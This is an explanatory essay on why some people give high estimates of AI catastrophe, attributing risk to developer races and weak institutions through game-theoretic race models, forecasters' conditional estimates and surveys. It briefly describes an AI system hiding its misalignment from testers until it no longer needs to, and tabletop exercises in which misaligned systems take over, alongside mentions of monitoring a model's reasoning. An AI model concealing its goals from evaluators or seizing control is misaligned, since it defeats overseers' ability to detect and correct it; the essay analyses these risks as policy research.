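# High AI catastrophe estimates driven by race dynamics and institutional failure

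## What does it mean to say that AI catastrophe risk comes from the race?

Artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, kill a very large number of people, permanently escape human control, or do harm on a similar scale. Researchers, executives and forecasters often give a *catastrophe estimate*, which is a person's stated probability of such an outcome and is usually called P(doom) online. People differ on how bad a disaster must be to count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count events that kill at least 100 million people or are about as bad morally.

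Some people give a high estimate because they doubt that anyone will work out how to make very capable AI safe. Others think it can be done but doubt that anyone will take the time. They see AI companies competing with one another and the United States competing with China, and they expect the competitors to hurry, cut safety work and escape weak rules. Part of the industry now shares the worry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the most capable systems so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. The obstacle, according to the paper, is each firm's fear that its competitors would keep going at full speed while it held back.

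### Difficulty, competition and weak institutions

A catastrophe estimate can draw on three sources of danger. One is the technical difficulty of alignment. A system is *aligned*, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend, and nobody yet knows how hard it will be to align systems far more capable than today's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the question open and hotly disputed, partly because no experiment can settle it before such systems exist. A developer's *safety effort* is the time, staff and computing power it spends on making its systems safe instead of more capable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) describes how each of a laboratory's chips can serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, but only one of these at a time.

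Competition is another source. A developer that arrives first may win customers or, if it is a state, military power, but the danger it adds by hurrying falls on everybody. Gan uses the term *hazard externality* for the part of that danger that falls on others, which the developer therefore ignores. In his model, with three equal laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. So a laboratory can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still go faster than the three would if they decided together.

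The institutions that could restrain the competitors may also be too weak to do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, grouped this weakness with competition as structural risk. At the time, most analysts sorted AI dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Both categories direct attention to one agent, a careless engineer or a malicious user, whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk about the same, because the incentives push the next agent the same way. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to study why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

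Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a purely technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so would different pressures. Governments normally change such pressures through regulation and liability law, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the usual obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence. The problem is worse between countries, because no authority above them can impose rules.

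One car crash is weak evidence about extinction, but it shows why classifying dangers by their last causal step is misleading. A disaster that looks like an alignment failure may have happened because someone was rushing and no one had the power to slow them down.

### A test for race-driven estimates

A *race-driven estimate* is a catastrophe estimate that would fall substantially if developers stopped competing on speed. Comparing two probabilities from the same person shows how much their estimate depends on the race. The first assumes that developers keep competing on speed. The second assumes that a rule holds every developer to a safe pace, with development continuing but slowly enough to give safety work much more time. Each is a *conditional estimate*, meaning a catastrophe estimate that assumes a stated condition.

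Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both expect the race to continue and both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 60 percent. Without the race, Ana's estimate would be 55 percent and Ben's would be 10. Ending the race would therefore remove 5 points of Ana's estimate and 50 points of Ben's. A survey that recorded only their 60 percent estimates would show them as agreeing. But Ben has strong reason to want a rule limiting the speed of AI development, while Ana has reason to think such a rule would mostly delay the catastrophe. Her hopes lie in a technical breakthrough or in nobody building the systems.

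The comparison has to hold *every* developer to the safe pace. If only one slows down, its rivals may still create the danger, and the comparison won't show how much of the risk comes from the race. The comparison also has to let AI development continue. If it assumed a world in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, Ana's and Ben's estimates would both drop to almost nothing, and the test would no longer distinguish them. "Substantially" has no natural cut-off. An estimate that falls from 60 percent to 35 percent is partly race-driven, and there is little point in forcing it into a single category.

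Weak institutions raise Ben's estimate by lowering the chance that anybody imposes the safe pace. If he puts that chance at one in five, his overall estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 percent. If he puts it at four in five, the result is 20 percent, though he has not changed his mind about the technology or about what a race would do. His overall estimate stays at 60 percent only if he expects the institutions to fail completely. A high race-driven estimate therefore always depends partly on a political forecast, which published estimates seldom state separately.

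### Why the sources of risk do not add up

The risks from difficulty and competition can't just be added together, because the two interact, as the invented probabilities below illustrate.

| How hard alignment turns out to be | With a race | Every developer at a safe pace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Demanding, but solvable with time | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Close to unsolvable | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

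If alignment is easy, even a hurried developer gets it right. But alignment prevents only takeover by a misaligned system, which is one of several routes to catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. A group could still use an aligned system to seize power, or a state could start a war to stop its rival from finishing first. Racing makes such a war more likely, which is why there is a small gap in the top row.

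Racing adds the most risk if alignment is difficult but can be solved with enough time. To explain why, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of systems, and to use it for safety work, before a stronger one replaces it. As a result, they know less when they reach each level of capability than they would have without the race. Competition also draws staff and computing power away from safety work. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states in a race have an incentive to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable.

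Advocates of speed have a serious reply, which is that safety researchers need capable systems to study and to use as assistants, so slowing capability would slow safety research too. If safety progress depended only on the capability of the available systems, the 50-point gap in the middle row would shrink towards zero. The halving argument partly answers this because it compares how much safety work gets done at each level of capability, not in each calendar year. But it still assumes that extra months with the same system keep producing results, which may not be true for the hardest problems.

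Fudenberg and Koh's model makes the dependence on time easy to calculate. Capability can advance at any speed from zero to one, while a safety threshold, standing for alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed between zero and one. Danger arises only while the leading developer's capability is above the threshold. Suppose the two start level and the leader races for a year. If safety moves at half of full speed, the leader ends up six months' worth of progress too far ahead, and a pause of twelve months closes the gap. If safety moves at 95 percent of full speed, a pause of under three weeks is enough. At 5 percent the pause would have to last nineteen years. (These speeds are illustrations, and the model leaves out any way for developers to quicken safety research by spending more on it.)

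At that last speed, a safe pace is hard to tell from a halt, which explains the bottom row of the table. The 85 percent figure there is for a rule that slows developers but eventually lets them proceed. If the rule made them wait until it was safe to proceed, they might never build the systems, and the figure would be far lower even though no one had solved alignment.

Gan's model reaches the same conclusion in a different way. He divides the danger into *state hazard*, which builds up for every month that a system of a given capability is in use, and *step hazard*, which comes with each gain in capability. Accumulated safety knowledge reduces both. Without that learning in the formula, delay has no benefit, because slower development only adds months of exposure. Attributing a high risk estimate to the race therefore assumes that time and effort can solve the safety problem. Someone who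 thinks alignment is close to impossible may still deplore the race, but cannot attribute most of a 90 percent estimate to it.

The interaction also means that the share of the risk attributed to each cause depends on which is removed first. In the middle row, the probability with a race is 60 percent. Ending the race while alignment stays demanding lowers it by 50 points, to 10 percent, and making alignment easy while the race continues lowers it by 55, to 5 percent. Those reductions sum to 105 points, but doing both lowers the probability by only 58, to 2 percent. Removing the race therefore accounts for 86 percent of the total fall if it is done first and 5 percent if it is done second. So "most of the risk comes from the race" can be true in one order and false in the other, and Gan's calculated split between two parts of the competitive pressure also varies with the order. The race/no-race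 test avoids this problem by always removing the race first, with the difficulty of alignment held where the person believes it to be.

### Two pictures of the race

Whether competitors could stop racing depends on what each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, a *Nash equilibrium* is a stable outcome in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would want to leave for the other shop alone. A situation can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

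Writers on AI mostly argue over two games. The *prisoner's dilemma* below uses payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the pro-racing view that these payoffs represent. The *trust game*, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, uses Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, assigned to the players to match their verbal definition. In each cell, state A's payoff comes first.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
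|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payoff numbers are arbitrary except for their ranking within each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each state 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. In the trust game, A still does better by racing if B races (1 rather than 0), but if B holds back, A does better by holding back too (10 rather than 2). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but doubt about whether the other will hold back can lead them to race.

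The dilemma becomes the trust game only if the payoff for racing *alone* drops below the payoff for shared restraint. Lowering the payoff for mutual racing is not enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut it from 2 to 1 in their table to account for the dangers of racing, and racing remains each side's better choice whatever the other does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries, each comparing its expected gain from speeding up while the other does not with the harm of a catastrophe that both would suffer. They face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and a coordination game with the trust game's two equilibria if the harm is larger. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* concludes that a high enough catastrophe estimate, held by the people who decide, changes which game they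 are in.

The answer affects what anyone should do about the race. In a *unilateral halt*, one developer or state stops frontier development (work on the most capable systems) while its rivals remain free to continue. In both games, if the rival keeps racing, the one that stops gets 0, the worst payoff. More technical safety research addresses the difficulty of alignment. In the invented table, it would move the world from the middle row towards the top row while the race continued. A *common rule* acts on the race itself by setting a binding limit on the speed or risk of development for every competing developer. In a *coordinated halt*, which goes further, all major developers or states stop frontier development together.

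Both joint responses need *verification*, a way for each party to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that believes its rival will speed up wants to speed up as well. In a trust game, reliable checks may be nearly enough, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back does not want to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma it would cheat even then, so the agreement also needs penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, which is easier to solve.

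## Which high estimates rest on competition and weak institutions?

Most people who publish a catastrophe estimate give a single number, so the race/no-race test can't be applied to it. The closest substitute is a forecast that gives a separate risk for each of several ways governments and companies might behave. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five such ways, each needing less political will than the one before. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated safety effort.

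Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Alignment is equally hard in both cases, so the 68-point difference comes from how people respond to the problem. The race doesn't account for all of it, because a company with no rivals would also fall under Plan E if its managers didn't care about safety. His estimate therefore depends heavily on institutions, which might provide other things besides restraint between competitors.

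Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. He weighs how likely each plan is as well as how much it would help. So someone can think that international cooperation would remove most of the danger and still work on something else.

### The estimates behind *AI 2040*

Greenblatt is also one of six authors of *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit. It recommends a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China and compares this with several alternatives. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports co-author Eli Lifland's estimates for each option. Lifland estimated the chance of *avoiding* a takeover by misaligned AI, so the table below subtracts his figures from 100. The letters in the table don't exactly match those of Greenblatt's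 earlier plans.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Risk of misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% |
| B: the US sabotages China's programme and spends the lead on safety | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation slows US developers | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
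| D: developers race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% |

Lifland's risk estimate falls by 47 points between Plan D and Plan A, which makes it race-driven by any reasonable cut-off. But the plans differ in safety effort as well as speed. He expects 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A. Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet he puts its risk 15 points lower. Either he thinks those extra weeks reduce the risk a great deal, or he attributes part of the drop to the leading company working harder on safety.

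Lifland says he is very much not confident in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors' figures support that ranking. The individual authors roughly agree on how dangerous a well-organised slowdown would be, with estimates of takeover risk under Plan A ranging from 19 to 30 percent. They disagree much more about a race. For Plan D, Greenblatt puts the risk at 45 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, puts it at 90 percent.

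An overall estimate also needs the odds of each plan, and five of the authors put 25 to 50 percent on Plan D and 3 to 15 percent on Plan A. Combining Lifland's risks with any odds within the authors' ranges for the five plans, scaled to add up to 100 percent, gives a total between 56 and 67 percent. This is nobody's actual estimate, since it mixes several people's judgements and leaves out other paths such as an indefinite halt. But, as in Ben's case, a pessimistic political forecast keeps the total high.

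### Why Kokotajlo thinks time would help

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A, which is lower than any of the authors' figures for a misaligned takeover under the same plan. These estimates could be consistent if some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe, but the mismatch suggests that none of them is precise to the nearest five points.

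He expects so large a drop because he thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not quickly. A misaligned system that understands its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on finding each fault in testing and fixing it. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and restart training with a different design. Each delay might be short, but together they would take far longer than the few months a leading company could spare.

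Even a decade might not be enough if humans did all the alignment research themselves. Kokotajlo hopes a slowdown would give researchers time to build AI systems about as capable as human experts, confirm that they are honest, and set a vast number of them to work on alignment. His low figure for Plan A depends on the technical assumption that this would work. Someone who doubts that such systems could be trusted with the work would keep a high estimate even after the race had ended.

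He also draws on about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. Most of them started a few months before AI research became automated, and players could act as they thought their characters would. Usually the countries and companies raced to beat one another, and let the AI systems improve themselves to get ahead. By the end, the systems could easily have taken over if they were misaligned. About ten exercises started with an informal understanding between the United States and China to pursue something like Plan A, and on average these went much better.

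The exercises give some evidence about how people behave under competitive pressure, but very little about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AI systems decided whether those systems were aligned. The exercises also suggest that slowing down isn't enough by itself. In roughly two of the exercises that began with an agreement, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent, and alignment research made little progress over several years. A new US administration then lifted the limits, development sped up again, and misaligned systems took over.

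### When most of the danger lies in race scenarios

A forum author who had built a simple model of the race between the United States and China gave two probabilities of catastrophe that most people leave out: about 60 percent overall, "mostly race scenarios", and about 45 percent without a race. At first sight these figures are hard to reconcile, because if most of the catastrophes happen in a race, ending the race should prevent most of them.

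It doesn't follow, because a race can be the setting of a catastrophe that would have happened anyway. (Most road crashes happen in dry weather, because most driving does.) Suppose the author thinks a race is 80 percent likely. For the overall estimate to come to 60, the risk in a race must then be about 64 percent:

0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 45 ≈ 60.

Under these assumptions, about 85 percent of the total risk lies in scenarios with a race. But ending the race everywhere would lower the estimate by only a quarter, from 60 to 45 percent.

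The author explained that developers with more time would use known safety methods, such as monitoring a system's written reasoning and restricting what it can do. Those methods would prevent some catastrophes, but not in the worlds where they don't help because aligning a superintelligence is hard. This person is therefore much closer to Ana than to Ben in the earlier example, though the phrase "mostly race scenarios" would suggest the opposite. The pair deserves more attention than its informal origin would normally justify, because so few people have published one.

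### Carelessness without competition

Another essayist on the same subject can't see how the risk of extinction could be below 25 percent on the current path, judging by the general quality of the effort. The essayist says that successful attempts at very hard things look like the Apollo programme, where engineers worked through small details and planned for remote possibilities, but that AI development looks more like the world's response to COVID. According to the essayist, more than 100 times as much is invested in making AI more capable as in making it safe, and developers behave as if alignment were easy even though researchers disagree widely about how hard it is. In cryptography, by contrast, the essayist notes that experts commonly spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anybody uses it.

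Rivalry could explain some of this, since careful work takes time. But the essayist says companies neglect several problems they could address without slowing down much. The essay also describes a world in which companies still race but take the dangers seriously and invest accordingly, and allows that the risk there could be below 25 percent. The estimate therefore rests on weak institutions, and it might fall a good deal even if the race continued.

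The essayist's minimum of 25 percent comes from intuition, not calculation. The argument also depends on alignment being hard, because people sometimes solve easier problems carelessly. It does show that someone could expect AI companies to make bad decisions even without competitors. Limiting the speed of development would give such companies more time but would not make them use it well.

### Estimates that rest on technical difficulty

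By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longstanding writers on AI risk, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone, however careful its builder was. In their account, competition matters mainly because it makes someone more likely to build such a system soon and makes stopping harder.

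Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt because they think a rule that merely slowed every developer would do little to reduce the danger. Much still depends on politics in their view, since governments could avert the catastrophe by preventing anybody from building the system. Kokotajlo thinks people could use a few years of slower development to solve alignment, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they would very probably fail.

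### How earlier estimates dealt with competition

The best-known attempt to break a catastrophe estimate into steps gives competition no number of its own. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied the probabilities of six premises about what would happen by 2070, each assuming that the ones before it were true:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works, and will be able to afford them.
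2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power in ways that do great damage, over a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

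The result was about 5 percent in April 2021, and Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The third premise is about technical difficulty. Competition is most clearly relevant to the fourth, which involves someone deciding to deploy a system that may be unsafe. Carlsmith lists "externalities and competition" first among the factors that make that decision more likely. Competition may also strengthen the incentives in the second premise.

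The probabilities of the steps are multiplied, so a change in any one of them changes the total in proportion. If ending the race halved the probability of the fourth premise and left the others unchanged, a 10 percent estimate would fall to 5 percent. But if the third premise were almost certainly false, the total would stay close to zero however hard the developers competed. Carlsmith's method could therefore produce a race-driven estimate or a difficulty-driven one, depending on how much of the fourth probability a person attributes to competition.

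Also in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible. The scenarios included takeovers by misaligned systems, war and deliberate misuse. The respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario stood out as the main source of danger. We can't tell from the survey how many of them held race-driven estimates, because a takeover would be counted the same way whether it happened because a company hurried or would have happened however much time was taken.

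### What surveys and forecasting records can tell us

Larger surveys have the same limitation and produce lower estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who on aggregate gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 percent. Respondents did not have to say what they expected developers to do in the meantime, so one who answered 5 percent might have thought alignment was easy, or might have assumed that governments would step in.

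People who work on the problem give higher figures, as expected, since they chose to work on it. At one recent summit of people concerned with AI safety, the median estimate of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. The question did not specify AI, or a race between AI developers, as the cause. Rendall and his co-authors argue in detail that racing adds to the danger, but it remains unclear how much of the 25 percent estimate racing accounts for.

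That leaves a few people who have published estimates for different conditions, several of whom wrote *AI 2040* together. Their forecasting records count in their favour. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in forecasting AI in 2025, and Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* closely resembles the actual 2026. But those forecasts covered AI progress over a few years and could be checked against events, whereas nobody will find out whether 28 percent was a good estimate of Plan A's risk if governments never attempt it.

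Such estimates may also exaggerate the effect of an agreement itself. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, their leaders would probably already understand the danger, and a frightening accident might have persuaded the public. Those conditions would lower the risk somewhat even without the agreement. A forecaster imagining Plan A would find it hard to exclude them, so part of the 47-point fall in Lifland's figures may be due to those conditions rather than the plan.

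## Why would a developer that fears catastrophe still cut safety?

Forecasters who blame the race expect competition to make developers cut safety even when the people running them understand the danger and would themselves die in an extinction. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known explanation of how this could happen. In its model, no team wants a disaster, but the teams can still end up running a very high risk of one.

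### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk because the losers never finish a system.

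Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.3. A team with a capability of only 0.7 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.2, for a score of 0.5, but the risk of disaster is then 80 percent instead of 40.

Each team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can be high because the competitors are already bitter rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be dangerous whoever won. They presume that the United States would have taken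 fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They add that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners on safety for a slightly better fighter jet.

Fear of catastrophe also enters the model through enmity. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, enmity is the loss from a rival's safe win divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured relative to the developer's own safe win. A developer that considers a disaster ten times as great a loss as a rival's safe win has an enmity of 0.1.

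### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by D and has chosen a safety level of s. If the runner-up accepts defeat, the leader's system works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. Accepting defeat is therefore worth s(1 − e). The runner-up could instead overtake by setting its own safety level just below s − D, which would make up for its lower capability. Winning that way is worth almost s − D. The runner-up accepts defeat if

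s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

So the leader can afford a safety level of at most D/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, explaining that at this point the gain from winning no longer compensates the runner-up for the extra risk. The table works it out for a lead of 0.2. (Capability and safety have no natural units, so the percentages illustrate the logic and predict nothing about real AI.)

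| Lead of 0.2 | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Runner-up's safety level | 0 | 0.3 |
| Risk of disaster | 80% | 50% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Runner-up's expected payoff | 0 | 0.3 |

If enmity is 0.4 and both teams start with complete safety, the leader wins and gets a payoff of 1, while the runner-up gets 0.6. But the runner-up could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.8. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to stay in front, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the runner-up's is 0.3. At that point, the runner-up would get slightly less than 0.3 by overtaking, and it already gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing. Both teams are worse off than when they started, but neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, so this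 is a Nash equilibrium.

The leader accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster because more caution would increase that chance. If it raised its safety level above 0.5 while the runner-up stayed at 0.3, the runner-up would win, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent. Even a leader that cared only about preventing disaster would choose 0.5 against that rival.

The derivation also uses only the runner-up's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the result would hold even if the leader's were much lower. A developer that greatly fears catastrophe may therefore cut safety because its closest rival fears catastrophe less.

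### Enmity, capability and the number of teams

Teams don't choose their lead, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk across many possible races. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and µ. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, willingness to take risks decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

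The next table applies their formulas to several values. The last three columns differ in what the teams know about one another.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
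| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ each reduce the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, except perhaps to favour lines of research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. They see more hope in lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

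Extra teams usually increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that gap averages one third with two teams and one sixth with five. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, for example, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. In a more recent model, which Gan cites, splitting an industry among more developers also moves its resources towards speed.

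In these formulas, a shared fear of catastrophe greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Suppose every team considers a disaster ten times as great a loss as defeat, so that enmity is 0.1. With public capabilities and a µ of 1, the average risk is about 10 percent for two teams and 22 percent for five, compared with 67 and 83 percent at an enmity of 1. That is still a high risk for people who all dread the outcome, and it comes entirely from races in which the leader is ahead by less than 0.1.

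### When knowing more adds to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, might be the strongest, so cutting safety may spoil a victory it would have won anyway. A runner-up that knows it is just behind has no such victory to spoil, so it has more reason to cut safety, and the leader has to respond.

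If teams already know their own capabilities, it is less clear whether they should also know one another's. When capabilities are private, a team takes large risks only if it knows it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, danger arises whenever the top two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is worse when µ is high because it is then unlikely that every team is weak. When µ and enmity are both low, public knowledge is safer, as the table's third row shows.

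Emery-Xu and colleagues limit the result further by adding luck. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which assumes that everybody knows exactly how effort turns into success. They replace this rule with a probability that depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m is the decisiveness and the lead is the difference between the two states' scores. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the safety levels approach those of the 2013 model.

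Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to bring victory. It also determines whether openness helps, because public information makes states compete less if they find they are far apart but more if they find they are close. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. When luck plays a larger part, close rivals gain less by cutting safety, and the discouraging effect of openness on those far behind matters more.

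So openness may be useful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar change in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. Scientists became secretive, funding rose sharply, and the United States later went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. (His colleagues' calculations had shown this to be improbable.)

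Secrecy and openness can each speed up a race, as two other cases suggest. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, it revealed that the race was close, and President Eisenhower began to treat speed as a priority, which he had not done before. The first American satellite reached orbit four months later.

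These examples make the theory easier to understand but are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and nobody can measure how decisive those races were. The bomb is also an imperfect example, because competition with Germany can't explain all of the Manhattan Project's haste. The researchers note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

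The case for secrecy also assumes that the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder building trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where developers can respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

A preemption model from December 2025 gives an even more troubling answer. In a *preemption* game, each player's main decision is whether to move before its rival does. Two states can deploy an advanced AI system, and whoever deploys first takes the whole prize. If the system is misaligned, both suffer the same harm. Let π be the probability that the system is aligned, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment and H the harm from a disaster. Then:

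- moving first is worth πV − (1 − π)H − I
- moving second is worth −(1 − π)H.

The expected harm appears in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves πV − I. A state therefore prefers to move first whenever the prize is worth more than I/π, however large the disaster would be.

For example, let π be 0.5, V 100, I 10 and H 1,000. Moving first is worth −460 and moving second −500, so moving first is better by 40. Each state will race for any prize worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. The range between those values is the "suicide region", where states deploy despite expecting to lose by it. If the disaster is ten times worse, with H at 10,000, the two moves are worth −4,960 and −5,000. Moving first is still better by 40, so states are just as willing to race, but the top of the suicide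 region rises to 10,020 and racing is self-destructive for a wider range of prizes.

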